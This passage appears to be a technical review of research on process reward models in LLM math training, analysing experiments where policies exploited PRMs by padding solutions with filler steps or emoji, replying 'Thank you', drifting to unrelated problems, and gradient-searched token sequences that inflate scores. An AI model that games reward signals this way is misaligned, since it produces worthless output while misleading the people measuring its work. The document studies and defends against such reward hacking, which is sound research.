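The choice of prompt probably accounts for part of the gain too. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the untrained model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, and training with random rewards raised this to about 71%. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) measured the same untrained model at 71.8% with its own set-up. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) concludes that a mismatch between training and testing makes the base model's starting accuracy look too low, and reports that the official chat format sharply lowers the base model's scores. The version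 already tuned to follow instructions gained only marginally from the same training. Some of the 21.4-point gain may therefore be ability that a better prompt would have revealed.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) isolates the prompt's influence by replacing each math question with random tokens. OLMo-2 policies trained on random rewards reached very different accuracies depending on whether the usual math instructions came before those tokens. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

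The effect of random rewards also varies between starting models. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse in the experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition newer than the model. The random-reward run must therefore use the same starting model, prompt and training problems as the proxy run.

If the random reward for a PRM scores each step randomly between 0 and 1, every extra step adds 0.5 on average, so the total favors long solutions. Shuffling the PRM's totals among solutions to the same problem avoids this. A further run that rewards only length can then show how much of the PRM's effect comes from length.

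### Proxy-only runs and mixed runs

Many experiments add a reward model's score to the exact reward instead of replacing it. Such a mixed run tests whether the policy learns anything from the reward model that it wouldn't learn from the answer check alone. It is a weak test of exploitation, because the exact reward still pushes the policy towards right answers. The reward model may therefore be easy to exploit even if the run doesn't collapse, but a collapse is strong evidence against the reward model or the way the experimenters used it.

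Reinforcement learning on a proxy reward alone has a poor record in math. Havrilla and colleagues found in 2024 that PPO on a reward model alone made performance worse. The DeepSeek-R1 paper later listed process reward models (PRMs) among its unsuccessful attempts, and Cheng and colleagues cite it for the usual explanation, that a policy can exploit rewards produced by a neural network.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, ran the most detailed early comparison of mixed rewards. (This Gao is not the one who worked with Schulman and Hilton.) The policy was Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, and the reward models started from the same model. PPO maximised the sum of three terms: 5 points for a right answer, the reward model's scores, and a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1. With the PRM, the policy received the sum of the step scores.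 Accuracy on the MATH test set was:

| Reward | Most likely output | Sampled output |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Answer check only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| With ORM | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| With PRM, after epoch 1 | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| With normalised PRM, after epoch 2 | 29.66% | 27.14% |
| With normalised PRM, after epoch 5 | 12.36% | 12.84% |
| With PRM and Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
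| With PRM and Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| With PRM, Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

The ORM changed nothing. Gao, Xu and colleagues suggest this is because an estimate of correctness adds no information when the reward already includes the exact result of the answer check. Their result doesn't show whether a policy would exploit this ORM without the answer check.

Training with the PRM seriously damaged the policy within one epoch, despite the answer check and the KL penalty. Solutions grew longer, with many more steps. In one example, the policy began with generic steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which the PRM scored between 0.93 and 0.98. It then wrote steps of a single word or emoji, which scored between 0.12 and 0.20. Even these low scores added to the total, which reached 146.42. A right answer earned 5 points, about 3% of that total.

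The researchers confirmed the cause by padding a finished solution themselves, with nonsense steps at the end or with copies of a middle step. Both kinds of padding raised the PRM's total far above the original's. A fixed penalty for each step didn't prevent this. Dividing the total by the number of steps worked better, but repeating the last sentence often enough could still raise the score. *DeepSeekMath*'s normalisation of process rewards only delayed the collapse, as the table shows.

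### Clip and Delta, worked through

Suppose a solution has three useful steps with PRM scores of 0.9 each, for a sum of 2.7. If the policy adds seven filler steps that score 0.5 each, the sum rises to 6.2, while the lowest score drops from 0.9 to 0.5. If a right answer adds 5 points, the unpadded solution earns 7.7 when it is right. A wrong solution with the same three useful steps and eleven filler steps earns 8.2.

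Gao, Xu and colleagues proposed two remedies. Let $s_k$ be the PRM's score for step $k$ of a solution with $K$ steps. Clip replaces it with

$$\min(s_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

where $\eta$ is a threshold. Steps above the threshold get 0 and the others get a negative reward, so extra steps can never raise the total. With $\eta = 0.8$, the three useful steps get 0 each and the seven filler steps get −0.3 each, for a total of −2.1.

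Delta pays the difference between neighbouring scores:

$$\begin{cases} s_k - s_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ s_{K-1} & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

When these are added up, every score cancels except $s_1$, the score of the first step. In the padded solution, the third step gets 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, the ninth gets 0.5 and the others get 0. The total is 0.9, the same as for the unpadded solution.

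| Rule | Three useful steps | With seven filler steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.7 | 6.2 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Clip, with $\eta = 0.8$ | 0 | −2.1 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Clip, then Delta | 0 | 0 |

Clip depends on a good threshold $\eta$. If $\eta$ were 0.4, Clip would not penalize the filler, and it does not penalize generic steps that score 0.98 at any threshold below 0.98.

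Delta leaves a smaller flaw that doesn't show in the totals. PPO credits each step with the rewards from that step onward. Under Delta, these add up to $s_k$ plus the reward for a right answer, except at the last step, where $s_k$ is left out. Training therefore slightly favours writing another step over finishing. The offsetting loss applies to the previous step, which the policy has already written. Applying Clip first removes this incentive, because no step can then score above 0.

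The combination gave the best result in the table for the most likely output, but it beat the answer check alone by only 0.86 points. With 5,000 test problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.65 points. The evidence from sampled outputs is stronger. Gao, Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with six policies of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and adding the PRM with both remedies raised sampled accuracy on MATH for all six, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. It raised the accuracy of the most likely output for five of the six. Once the remedies had stopped the padding, the PRM still contributed a little, but most of the improvement over the untrained policies came from the answer check.

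### Training on the lowest step score

The minimum in the table above is the rule behind PURE, the method that Cheng and colleagues introduce. People often rank finished solutions by their lowest step score, so the researchers argue that training should maximise the same quantity. If step $w$ has the lowest score, every step up to and including $w$ gets that score as its return, and every later step gets 0. In practice they use a smooth version, which multiplies each score $s_i$ by the weight

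$$\frac{e^{-s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-s_j/T}}$$

and adds up the results. With their setting of $T = 0.1$, the padded solution gets 0.503, very close to its minimum of 0.5.

In one wrong solution from the training data, the first three of nine steps only planned the work. Under the sum rule, those three steps had advantages of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while the six steps that did the solving had negative advantages, so a policy trained this way learns to plan and never solve. Under the minimum rule, all nine steps had negative advantages, and the first wrong step had the lowest.

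Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on the human step labels collected by Lightman and colleagues, then trained three Qwen2.5 policies on about 8,000 MATH problems. In the proxy-only runs they logged the exact reward without using it. In the mixed runs the exact reward was available for a random tenth of the problems. These are average accuracies over five competition-level benchmarks:

| Policy | Before training | PRM only | Exact reward only | PRM plus a tenth exact |
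|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

Training collapsed at about step 25 when the sum replaced the minimum, whether or not the run included the exact rewards. By step 80 the average benchmark score had dropped to around 30%, well below the untrained policy's score. The runs with the minimum were stable for at least 200 steps and matched the exact-reward run's MATH-500 accuracy in only about 30% of the training steps.

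The table reports the best saved checkpoint, which makes the PRM-only runs look better than they were. At step 270 of the PRM-only run, the exact reward fell sharply while the PRM's reward kept rising, and the researchers saw the same failure in every PRM-only experiment. The policy had learned to give replies with no solution in them, such as "Thank you," because the PRM scores them highly.

The mixed runs avoided that failure, but their lead is less certain than the averages suggest. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the mixed run beat the exact-reward run by 5.0 points on average, but 4.5 of those points come from AMC23, a benchmark with only 40 problems. The main comparison also lacks a random-reward run, which matters because Qwen2.5-Math-7B is the model that gained 21.4 points from random rewards. The missing run weakens the evidence that the PRM taught the policy something, but it doesn't affect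 the contrast between the sum and the minimum, since both runs began from the same model.

Two other failures came from how the researchers used the PRM. When they compared each step's reward with the average step reward of the other solutions, solutions with many steps were at a disadvantage, and the policy learned to write everything as one very long step. In a mixed run with the PRM's rewards doubled, long, highly repetitive solutions with right answers first appeared at training step 361, and training collapsed at step 365. The answer check accepted these solutions, the PRM's training data contained no such repetition, and the policy quickly learned to repeat itself. Treating the solutions as wrong did not help much, because the policy found forms of repetition that the detector missed. The researchers saved checkpoints only every 50 steps, so the start of the collapse could be seen only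 in the continuous log.

### Scoring the reasoning of right solutions only

An answer check stops being useful as a training signal when the policy gets good at the training problems, because GRPO gives every solution in a group zero advantage if all of them are right, and the policy learns nothing from that group. *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of solutions with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% during one run with Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, peaked at 46.3% and then declined.

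Their remedy uses a 20-billion-parameter language model that reads the problem, a reference solution and the policy's solution, and scores the reasoning as 0, 0.5 or 1. They call this model a PRM because it assesses the reasoning, although it gives a single score to the whole solution.

Training on the judge's score alone raised accuracy to 44.0% over the first 300 steps. Solutions then became much longer, while accuracy levelled off and began to fall. After step 600, accuracy dropped from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, as the judge's average score reached its maximum of 1.0. In its solutions, the policy was switching to an unrelated problem. For example, when asked to find every positive integer $n$ for which $n^2 + 1$ divides $n! + 1$, it began properly in all three samples. After 1,500 to 2,000 tokens, it drifted each time into the same exercise about two perpendicular vectors, solved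 it and gave 2 as the final answer.

This judge had looked reliable in an ordinary accuracy test. Its score matched the majority verdict of three human annotators on 91.2% of 500 solutions from the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, but those solutions contained nothing like the vector exercise.

PAPO keeps the judge but prevents it from rewarding wrong solutions. It computes one advantage from the answer check over the whole group and another from the judge's scores over the right solutions only, then adds them. For example, if a group has two right solutions and two wrong ones, the answer check contributes advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. If the judge gives the right solutions 1 and 0.5, its scores have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.25, which adds 1 to the first advantage and subtracts 1 from the second. The totals are 2, 0, −1 and −1. When all the solutions are right, the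 policy can still learn from the judge's scores.

Qwen2.5-7B reached 51.3% on OlympiadBench with this method. Multiplying the judge's score by the answer check's verdict also gives wrong solutions zero reward, but the model then reached only 46.7%. In groups with both right and wrong answers, the difference between 0 and 1 was so large that the judge's finer distinctions had little effect.

Tan and colleagues also ran the control that the other PRM experiments lack. They replaced the judge's scores with random numbers or with the length of the solution and left the rest of the method unchanged. OlympiadBench accuracy in these runs was:

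| Signal added to the answer check | Peak | Step 1,090 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 43.0% |
| Judge, right solutions only | 50.0% | 49.7% |
| Random, three levels, right solutions only | 42.4% | 37.4% |
| Random, five levels, right solutions only | 42.9% | 38.5% |
| Length, right solutions only | 47.0% | 40.5% |
| Length, all solutions | 43.1% | 1.7% |

Adding random signals gave worse results than adding no signal, so the judge's contribution doesn't come from adding arbitrary variation. Rewarding length helped briefly, then did harm. When wrong solutions could also earn the length reward, accuracy collapsed almost completely, much as it had under the judge alone.

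The answer check can't detect whether the policy still exploits the judge in solutions that reach the right answer. Under PAPO, solutions grew to about 4,600 tokens. On problems that both policies solved, 47.7% of PAPO's solutions contained an explicit step verifying the answer, compared with 22.7% for the policy trained on the answer check alone. These steps may be good practice or may just get a higher score from the judge, and someone would have to read the solutions to find out.

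### Updating or reshaping the PRM's rewards

A PRM that stays fixed during training becomes less accurate as the policy changes. PRIME, a method from Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), keeps training the PRM on the policy's latest solutions, labeled right or wrong by the answer check. The PRM is a language model, and its reward for each token depends on the log ratio of its probability for that token to a reference model's. If the policy finds an exploit that leads to wrong answers, training on those solutions lowers the PRM's reward for the exploit. This would not correct padding around a right answer, because the answer check would still label the solution right.

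Cheng and colleagues point out that such methods still rely heavily on the exact reward. In their comparison, a PRIME model built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.9%, close to the 49.3% of their own PRM-only run at its best checkpoint. Updating the PRM also complicates the measurement, because no single reward model is being tested. To compare proxy reward with accuracy across the whole run, researchers need to save the PRM at each checkpoint and rescore the solutions with one fixed version.

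Reward shaping offers a mathematical guarantee instead. In the classical form, potential-based shaping, every stage of a solution has a value $\Phi$ and each step earns the change in it:

$$F_k = \Phi_{k} - \Phi_{k-1}$$

Let $\Phi$ be the PRM's score for the latest step, and 0 before the first step and after the end. The three useful steps earn 0.9, 0 and 0, and finishing earns −0.9, so the total is 0. The padded solution also totals 0. Because these extra rewards add up to the same amount for every solution, they don't change which solution earns the most, and the best policy under the exact reward remains the best.

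*Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2026) adapts two more general methods of this kind. The first, generalized reward matching, subtracts the solution's average PRM score from each step's score. In the padded solution the average is 0.62, so each useful step earns 0.28, each filler step loses 0.12, and the total is 0. The PRM can then shift credit between the steps of one solution but can't make one solution worth more than another. The second method limits the PRM's total for wrong solutions and adds to it for right ones, so that a wrong solution can never score higher than a right one.

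They tested both methods on about 84,000 stored solutions to 5,750 multiple-choice questions, where each step had a label of 1 or −1. For each question, they checked which solutions had the highest total of PRM and exact reward. With the unmodified PRM, 44.8% of all solutions were right but did not have the highest total. Delta cut this to 0.6%, but 13.5% of all solutions were then wrong and had the highest total. With both shaping methods, the two errors fell to zero.

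The 13.5% probably overstates Delta's weakness in the original experiments. Forbes and colleagues appear to give the PRM and the exact reward equal weight. Under Delta, a wrong solution whose first step is labelled 1 then totals 1, which is more than the 0 for a right solution whose first step is labelled −1. Gao, Xu and colleagues gave 5 points for a right answer and used PRM scores between 0 and 1, so a right solution always totalled at least 5 under Delta and a wrong one at most 1.

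Forbes and colleagues rescored existing solutions and did not report training a policy. Their guarantee covers the best possible policy, but training may produce a much worse one. It also assumes an exact reward for every training problem, so it doesn't apply where the PRM is the only source of reward.

### Results on code

The training runs described above all used math problems, but Tan and colleagues also tested their math-trained policies on HumanEval, a coding benchmark. Adding the judge to the answer check during training raised accuracy from 39.3% to 52.5% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, from 61.6% to 63.9% for the 7-billion model and from 66.0% to 70.0% for the 14-billion one. These gains suggest that better reasoning in math carries over to code. They provide little evidence about how a reward model for code would fail, because no policy was rewarded for writing programs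 that exploit one.

The closest evidence on code still comes from the exploitation of weak or unprotected test suites. But a test suite is a fixed program, and a learned reward model for code may have quite different weaknesses.

The protocol for math problems also works for code with few changes. A fuller test suite provides the exact reward, and running it takes more compute than comparing two numbers. If the full suite is too slow to run on every program, running it on a random sample of programs from each training step still gives an unbiased estimate of the pass rate on that suite, as long as the sampling ignores the reward model's scores.

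## Finding out what a process reward model responds to

A training run can show that a policy exploits a PRM, but the reward curve doesn't show which features of the text earn the high scores. To find out, researchers can change one thing about a solution, score it again and compare the two scores. The score should stay the same if only the wording changes and fall if the reasoning no longer fits the question.

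### Edits with a known right response

These edits to solution A of the baker's problem show the idea:

| Edit | Example | What the score should do |
|---|---|---|
| Reword a step | "Each of the 3 trays holds 12 rolls, which makes 36" | Stay the same |
| Swap the question | Put solution A under a question about the length of a rope | Fall |
| Change the question's numbers | The question now has 4 trays of 10 rolls, but the solution still has 3 × 12 | Fall |
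| Insert a false assumption | "Assuming that one roll on each tray burned, half of 36 is 18" | Fall |
| Remove the question | Show the PRM only the three steps | Debatable |

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) applied eight kinds of edit to solutions from ProcessBench, a set of math solutions in which people have marked the errors. GPT-4o wrote the edits and checked that each worked as intended, and the researchers inspected cases where the score moved by more than 0.5. They released the result as a benchmark called PRM-BiasBench.

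They tested two PRMs with 7 billion parameters and different aims. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates the chance of eventual success after each step, so the researchers used the last step's score for the whole solution. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM looks for the first wrong step, so they used the lowest step score. The appendix gives these average changes, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
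|---|---|---|
| Reworded | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Made wordier | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Made more concise | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reordered within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Question swapped | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Question's numbers changed | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| False assumption inserted | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| Question removed | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

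Neither PRM reacts to harmless changes of wording. They differ more on harmful edits. Qwen reacts strongly to changed numbers and false assumptions, while Skywork reacts much less.

The main text reports that Skywork reliably penalises swapped questions, with score changes peaking near −0.8, while Qwen mostly keeps its high scores. This is hard to reconcile with the appendix, where Qwen has the larger average drop. Skywork's changes there have a mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most 15% of its scores can have fallen by 0.8 or more. The figures therefore don't show which PRM better detects a swapped question.

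The averages also depend on the scores before the edit. A solution that starts at 0.1 can lose at most 0.1, however well the PRM detects the damage, and ProcessBench includes many flawed solutions. Reporting the drop only for solutions that started above, say, 0.8 would avoid this problem.

Some of the inserted assumptions may also be harmless. In the published example, the new sentence assumes that two numbers are greater than 20 before the calculation continues. If the calculation never uses that assumption, a PRM that doesn't penalize it has made only a minor error. This could explain some of the cases in which Qwen's score barely moved.

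### Removing the question and swapping it

A large change in score matters for selection only if it changes which solution comes first. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, measured this by running best-of-n with edited inputs. Each reward model saw the policy's solutions with the right question, with no question or with a question from another problem. The researchers then checked the selected answer against the original problem. These are average accuracies over four math benchmarks:

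| Reward model | n | Policy alone | Right question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork PRM, 1.5B | 16 | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 16 | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3.1 ORM, 8B | 8 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1 PRM, 8B | 8 | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

Without the question, the reward models kept between 71% and 93% of the gain from best-of-n. The exact share is hard to judge from the Skywork rows, because the whole gain there is only 2 or 3 points. The Llama rows are more informative, and the ORM's loss of 3 points out of 10.4 isn't negligible.

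Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models judge whether a solution is consistent with itself more than whether it answers the question. That explanation fits, but a solution also repeats much of its question. Anyone who reads "3 × 12 = 36 rolls" knows how many trays there were, and can catch an arithmetic mistake without seeing the problem. But Solution B misreads the problem, adding the 5 afternoon rolls instead of subtracting them, and nobody could tell that this is wrong without the question. If most wrong solutions in the pool contain arithmetic slips, even a reward model that reads the question carefully would do almost as well without it. Sorting the wrong solutions into misreadings and arithmetic slips, then repeating the test on each group, would separate the two explanations.

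The results for swapped questions are easier to misinterpret, because a good reward model should lose accuracy on them. Every solution is wrong for the question now above it, so the model should score them all low and have little basis for ranking them. Accuracy should then fall to roughly that of the policy alone. It does so with the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM and both Llama models, which is evidence that their scores depend on the question when one is given. The small Skywork PRM keeps almost half of its gain under the wrong question, which suggests that its scores depend less on the question.

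Xu and colleagues also removed parts of the solution. Without the second half of the steps, the two Skywork PRMs lost nearly all of their gain, while the Llama ORM still reached 32.6%. When they changed the numbers in the question instead, the small Skywork PRM's scores moved more than under any other change to the question, especially on GSM8K. This agrees with the large drops for changed numbers in PRM-BiasBench.

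### Searching for token sequences that raise the score

Edits to ordinary solutions cover only the weaknesses that researchers think of. Tiwari and colleagues therefore also used the PRM's gradients to search for sequences of tokens that raise its score when added to a wrong solution. They ran the search on eight solutions to problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for high-school students, and then added the same tokens to eight wrong solutions from the 2025 competition. The average scores on the second set were:

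| PRM | No added tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | 0.305 | 0.529 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7B | 0.320 | 0.389 | 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7B | 0.287 | 0.282 | 0.245 |

The same 100 tokens tripled the small Skywork PRM's score on problems not used in the search. The sequences consisted mostly of formatting marks and connecting words such as "Therefore". Scores stayed high after small changes to the sequence, so the search had found a broad weakness rather than one specific string that worked.

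The two larger PRMs mostly resisted the attack. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that Skywork's size gave it some protection, and that Qwen's lowest-score rule helped because raising one step's score pushed others down. Alternatively, the search may have been too weak. On the eight solutions used for the search, Qwen's average score was 0.658 with no added tokens and 0.437 with the best 100 tokens found. Because the search did worse than adding nothing, its failure is poor evidence that Qwen is robust. With only eight solutions in each set, small differences such as 0.320 against 0.377 also mean little.

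These results describe a worst case, because a policy in training has no access to the PRM's gradients and would have to find such a sequence by sampling. It may find an easier way to raise its score.

### Two ways to collapse

For the third test, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with GRPO on the AIME 2024 problems. They used the PRM's scores as the only reward and logged accuracy separately.

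With the small Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8 while accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3% to 4%, or about one of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. The policy had learned to write elaborate mathematical reasoning that was wrong. A PRM that estimates the chance of success must learn what successful solutions look like, and here the policy could imitate their appearance without solving the problems.

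With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy answered every problem with the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." A PRM trained to find the first error finds none in this sentence because nothing in it is false.

The lowest-score rule favors outputs that claim nothing. Suppose each step of an honest attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting a low score. A ten-step solution then avoids low scores only 35% of the time, while a single sentence that claims nothing almost always avoids them. Once every output in a group is the same sentence, GRPO has no signal to push the policy back towards solving the problem. The "Thank you" replies that Cheng and colleagues saw were a similar collapse under a different PRM.

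The two collapses need different fixes. Giving zero reward to any response without a final answer would rule out the empty sentence, but it wouldn't fix Skywork's failure, because elaborate wrong solutions also end with an answer.

The policy could hardly solve any AIME problems before training, so its near-zero accuracy afterwards doesn't show that training damaged it. In almost every group, all the solutions were wrong, so even an excellent PRM would have had no correct solution to reward. The runs show that both PRMs give very high scores to worthless outputs, since a model that estimates the chance of success should not give 0.8 to solutions that are right less than 4% of the time. They don't show how training with these PRMs would affect a policy that solves a third of its problems. Testing that requires easier problems and a second run trained on the exact reward.

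### How much of the gain was style

Tiwari and colleagues then returned to editing, this time on the trained policy's own output. They took its solutions to AIME 2025 problems, had them reworded without changing the mathematics, and scored them again with the small Skywork PRM:

| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after GRPO | 0.641 |
| Policy after GRPO, reworded | 0.472 |

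Training raised the reward from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rewording lowered it to 0.472, removing 43% of the gain. The researchers attribute that 43% to style and the remaining 0.226 to content.

The content part is the reward that the policy earns through what it says rather than how it says it. Wrong mathematics can earn this reward too, and the accuracy figures give no sign that the content part reflects better reasoning. Judging by the AIME 2024 accuracy, nearly all of the 0.395 was exploitation, so the 43% describes only one kind of exploitation.

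The comparison also lacks a control, because the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions but report no reworded score for the untrained policy. Suppose rewording by a stronger model would have raised the untrained policy's score from 0.246 to 0.30 by tidying its prose. The gain between reworded solutions would then be only 0.172, and style would account for 0.223 of the original 0.395 gain, or 56%. If rewording instead lowered the untrained policy's score by 0.02, the average change for the larger Skywork PRM on ordinary solutions, style's share would be 38%. Every edit in this kind of diagnosis needs the same control, which means applying it to solutions from before and after optimisation and comparing the two changes in score.

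Rewording lowered the optimised solutions' scores by 0.169, although it had barely affected those of ordinary solutions. The two tests used Skywork PRMs of different sizes, which may explain the difference. But the difference would also be expected if training had led the policy to use phrasings that are rare in ordinary solutions. A PRM's scores can therefore change little with style on a fixed set of solutions, even if the PRM rewards style in a trained policy's output.

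### Are PRMs fluency detectors?

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluent text and don't verify reasoning. The evidence supports this best for the small Skywork PRM, which gave high scores to strings of connecting words and to elaborate wrong solutions.

The claim that PRMs detect fluency is too strong for Qwen. When the researchers changed the numbers in a question but left the solution's text alone, Qwen's score fell by 0.85 on average. A fluency detector's score would not have changed, because the text was the same. A simpler explanation for Qwen's collapse is that the PRM was built to check for errors and not for progress. The 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM falls in between, with a drop of 0.45 for changed numbers, and the researchers didn't train a policy against it.

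A PRM needs better training if it can't tell right steps from wrong ones. If it can, but still accepts an empty answer, it may only need a different rule for turning step scores into a reward.

### Training the PRM against an adversary

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train a PRM together with a second model, the generator, whose task is to deceive it. Both start from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The generator takes a correct step from a reference solution in MATH and rewrites it, trying to make it wrong in a way that the PRM won't notice. A program then compares the rewritten step with the original, using symbolic algebra, numerical evaluation and checks on units and quantities, and decides whether it really is wrong. The rewards are:

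| Rewritten step | PRM's verdict | Generator's reward | PRM's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Still right | Right | −1 | +1 |
| Still right | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

The two models take turns, with five updates each. Half of the PRM's training steps are correct ones from the reference solutions. The rest come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the PRM can still detect earlier exploits.

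The generator's mistakes become subtler over training. In one problem, a die's faces change after the first roll, and the task is to find the probability of a 2 on the second. The first roll is odd with probability 1/3, and a 2 then has probability 1/3. It is even with probability 2/3, and a 2 then has probability 1/6. The right answer is 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/6 = 2/9. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later it worked out both cases correctly but took their unweighted average, 1/4, even though an even roll is twice as likely as an odd one.

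The generator can exploit errors in the checking program. It earns +1 when the program marks a step wrong and the PRM marks it right, so it can score by writing a correct step that the program wrongly rejects. The PRM then loses a point for a correct judgment and learns to reject good steps. Auditing the program on the generator's output from late in training would show how often this happens.

Juneja and colleagues first tested the finished PRM by letting it guide four language models through five math benchmarks, choosing among up to five candidates for each step. They report an average gain of 3.4 points over the strongest earlier PRM, which learned from labels produced by tree search, but weighting their published benchmark scores equally gives a gain of about 2.3 points. One published average must be wrong, because it puts the new PRM 12.6 points ahead with Gemma-3-27B, while its lead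 never exceeds 6.4 points on any single benchmark. The new PRM brought no gain with any of the four models on MATH500, the benchmark closest to the training data.

They also tested the PRM under fresh optimisation, by training Gemma-3-12B with GRPO on MATH. The results for three of the benchmarks were:

| Reward | MATH500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.8% | 43.2% | 35.6% |
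| Answer check only | 80.0% | 48.2% | 40.0% |
| With the tree-search PRM | 83.0% | 51.6% | 43.2% |
| With the adversarially trained PRM | 86.8% | 58.6% | 48.0% |

These are the best results for any of the rewards, which is somewhat surprising because the reward included the sum of the step scores, the rule that led to padding in earlier experiments. Padding may have been limited because the total also included the exact reward for a right answer, and because a KL penalty and a low learning rate kept the policy near its starting point. The researchers report final accuracies but not the PRM's reward curve, so the results show that the PRM helped when combined with the exact reward in a run of that length, but not what would happen in a longer run on the PRM alone.

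The training game also excludes the outputs that ended the earlier runs. A rewritten step counts only if it is between half and twice the length of the original and fairly similar to it in meaning, so the generator can never submit an emoji, a repeated sentence or an announcement that it will now solve the problem. The PRM learns to catch subtle errors in serious attempts, but a policy under heavy optimisation may stop making serious attempts. The PRM also misses some errors in serious attempts. It accepted a solution that applied the alternating series test to a series whose terms don't alternate, and another that used Jensen's inequality outside the range where it holds.

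### Training on comparisons between steps

In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to a shortage of wrong steps in the training data. In the 800,000 human labels collected by Lightman and colleagues, 73.1% of steps are correct even though only 14.2% of solutions are, because a wrong solution usually contains many right steps before its first mistake. A PRM trained on each label separately learns that steps are usually right. Agrawal and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 69.3% of wrong steps and rejected only 4.3% of right ones on *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues' benchmark of fine-grained reasoning errors.

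Their method, PRISM, continues training this PRM on pairs of steps that follow the same partial solution. It applies the usual preference loss, $-\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-)$, to single steps, where $r^+$ is the score of the right next step and $r^-$ is the score of the wrong one. The human labels yield about 26,000 such pairs. To get more, the researchers use a later step from the same solution as the wrong next step. For example, after "3 × 12 = 36 rolls", the right next step is "half of 36 is 18", and the wrong one is "18 − 5 = 13", which is true and relevant but doesn't follow yet. This brings the total to about 220,000 pairs without new labels.

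Training then moves from easy pairs to hard ones, with difficulty measured by the gap between the PRM's two scores. The method drops pairs in which the wrong step scores higher, to keep training stable. This is an odd choice for a method meant to stop PRMs from overrating wrong steps, because those pairs are the clearest cases of overrating. The final training set has about 132,000 pairs.

On PRMBench, the changes were:

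| PRM | Wrong steps accepted | Right steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen PRM | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Enlarged data, each step labelled separately | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% |

The extra data alone did little, so most of the improvement comes from the comparisons and the ordering of the pairs. The improvement largely disappears on ProcessBench, where a combined score for finding errors and accepting sound solutions rose from 81.8 to 82.4 on GSM8K problems but fell by between 0.2 and 1.9 points on the three harder sets.

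Agrawal and colleagues argue that the trade is still worthwhile, because false accepts limit what best-of-n can achieve while false rejects only slow it down. For a reward model that only accepts or rejects, with false-accept rate $a$, false-reject rate $b$ and a share $p$ of right solutions, accuracy at large n approaches

$$\frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b) + (1-p)\,a}$$

Their point holds when $a$ is zero, because the limit is then 1 whatever the value of $b$. Here $a$ is far from zero. If $p$ = 0.3 and we use the step error rates as a stand-in for error rates on whole solutions, the limit is 37% for the original PRM and 44% for PRISM. It would be 47% if PRISM had kept the original's low false-reject rate. So false rejects also lower the limit, as long as some wrong solutions are accepted.

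The researchers report gains of up to 33% in best-of-n and up to 22% in guided search on math and code. Unlike in standard best-of-n, they add up the PRM's scores for all solutions with the same answer and choose the answer with the highest total. A single badly overrated solution can rarely win this way, so we can learn little from these results about errors at the very top of the PRM's ranking.

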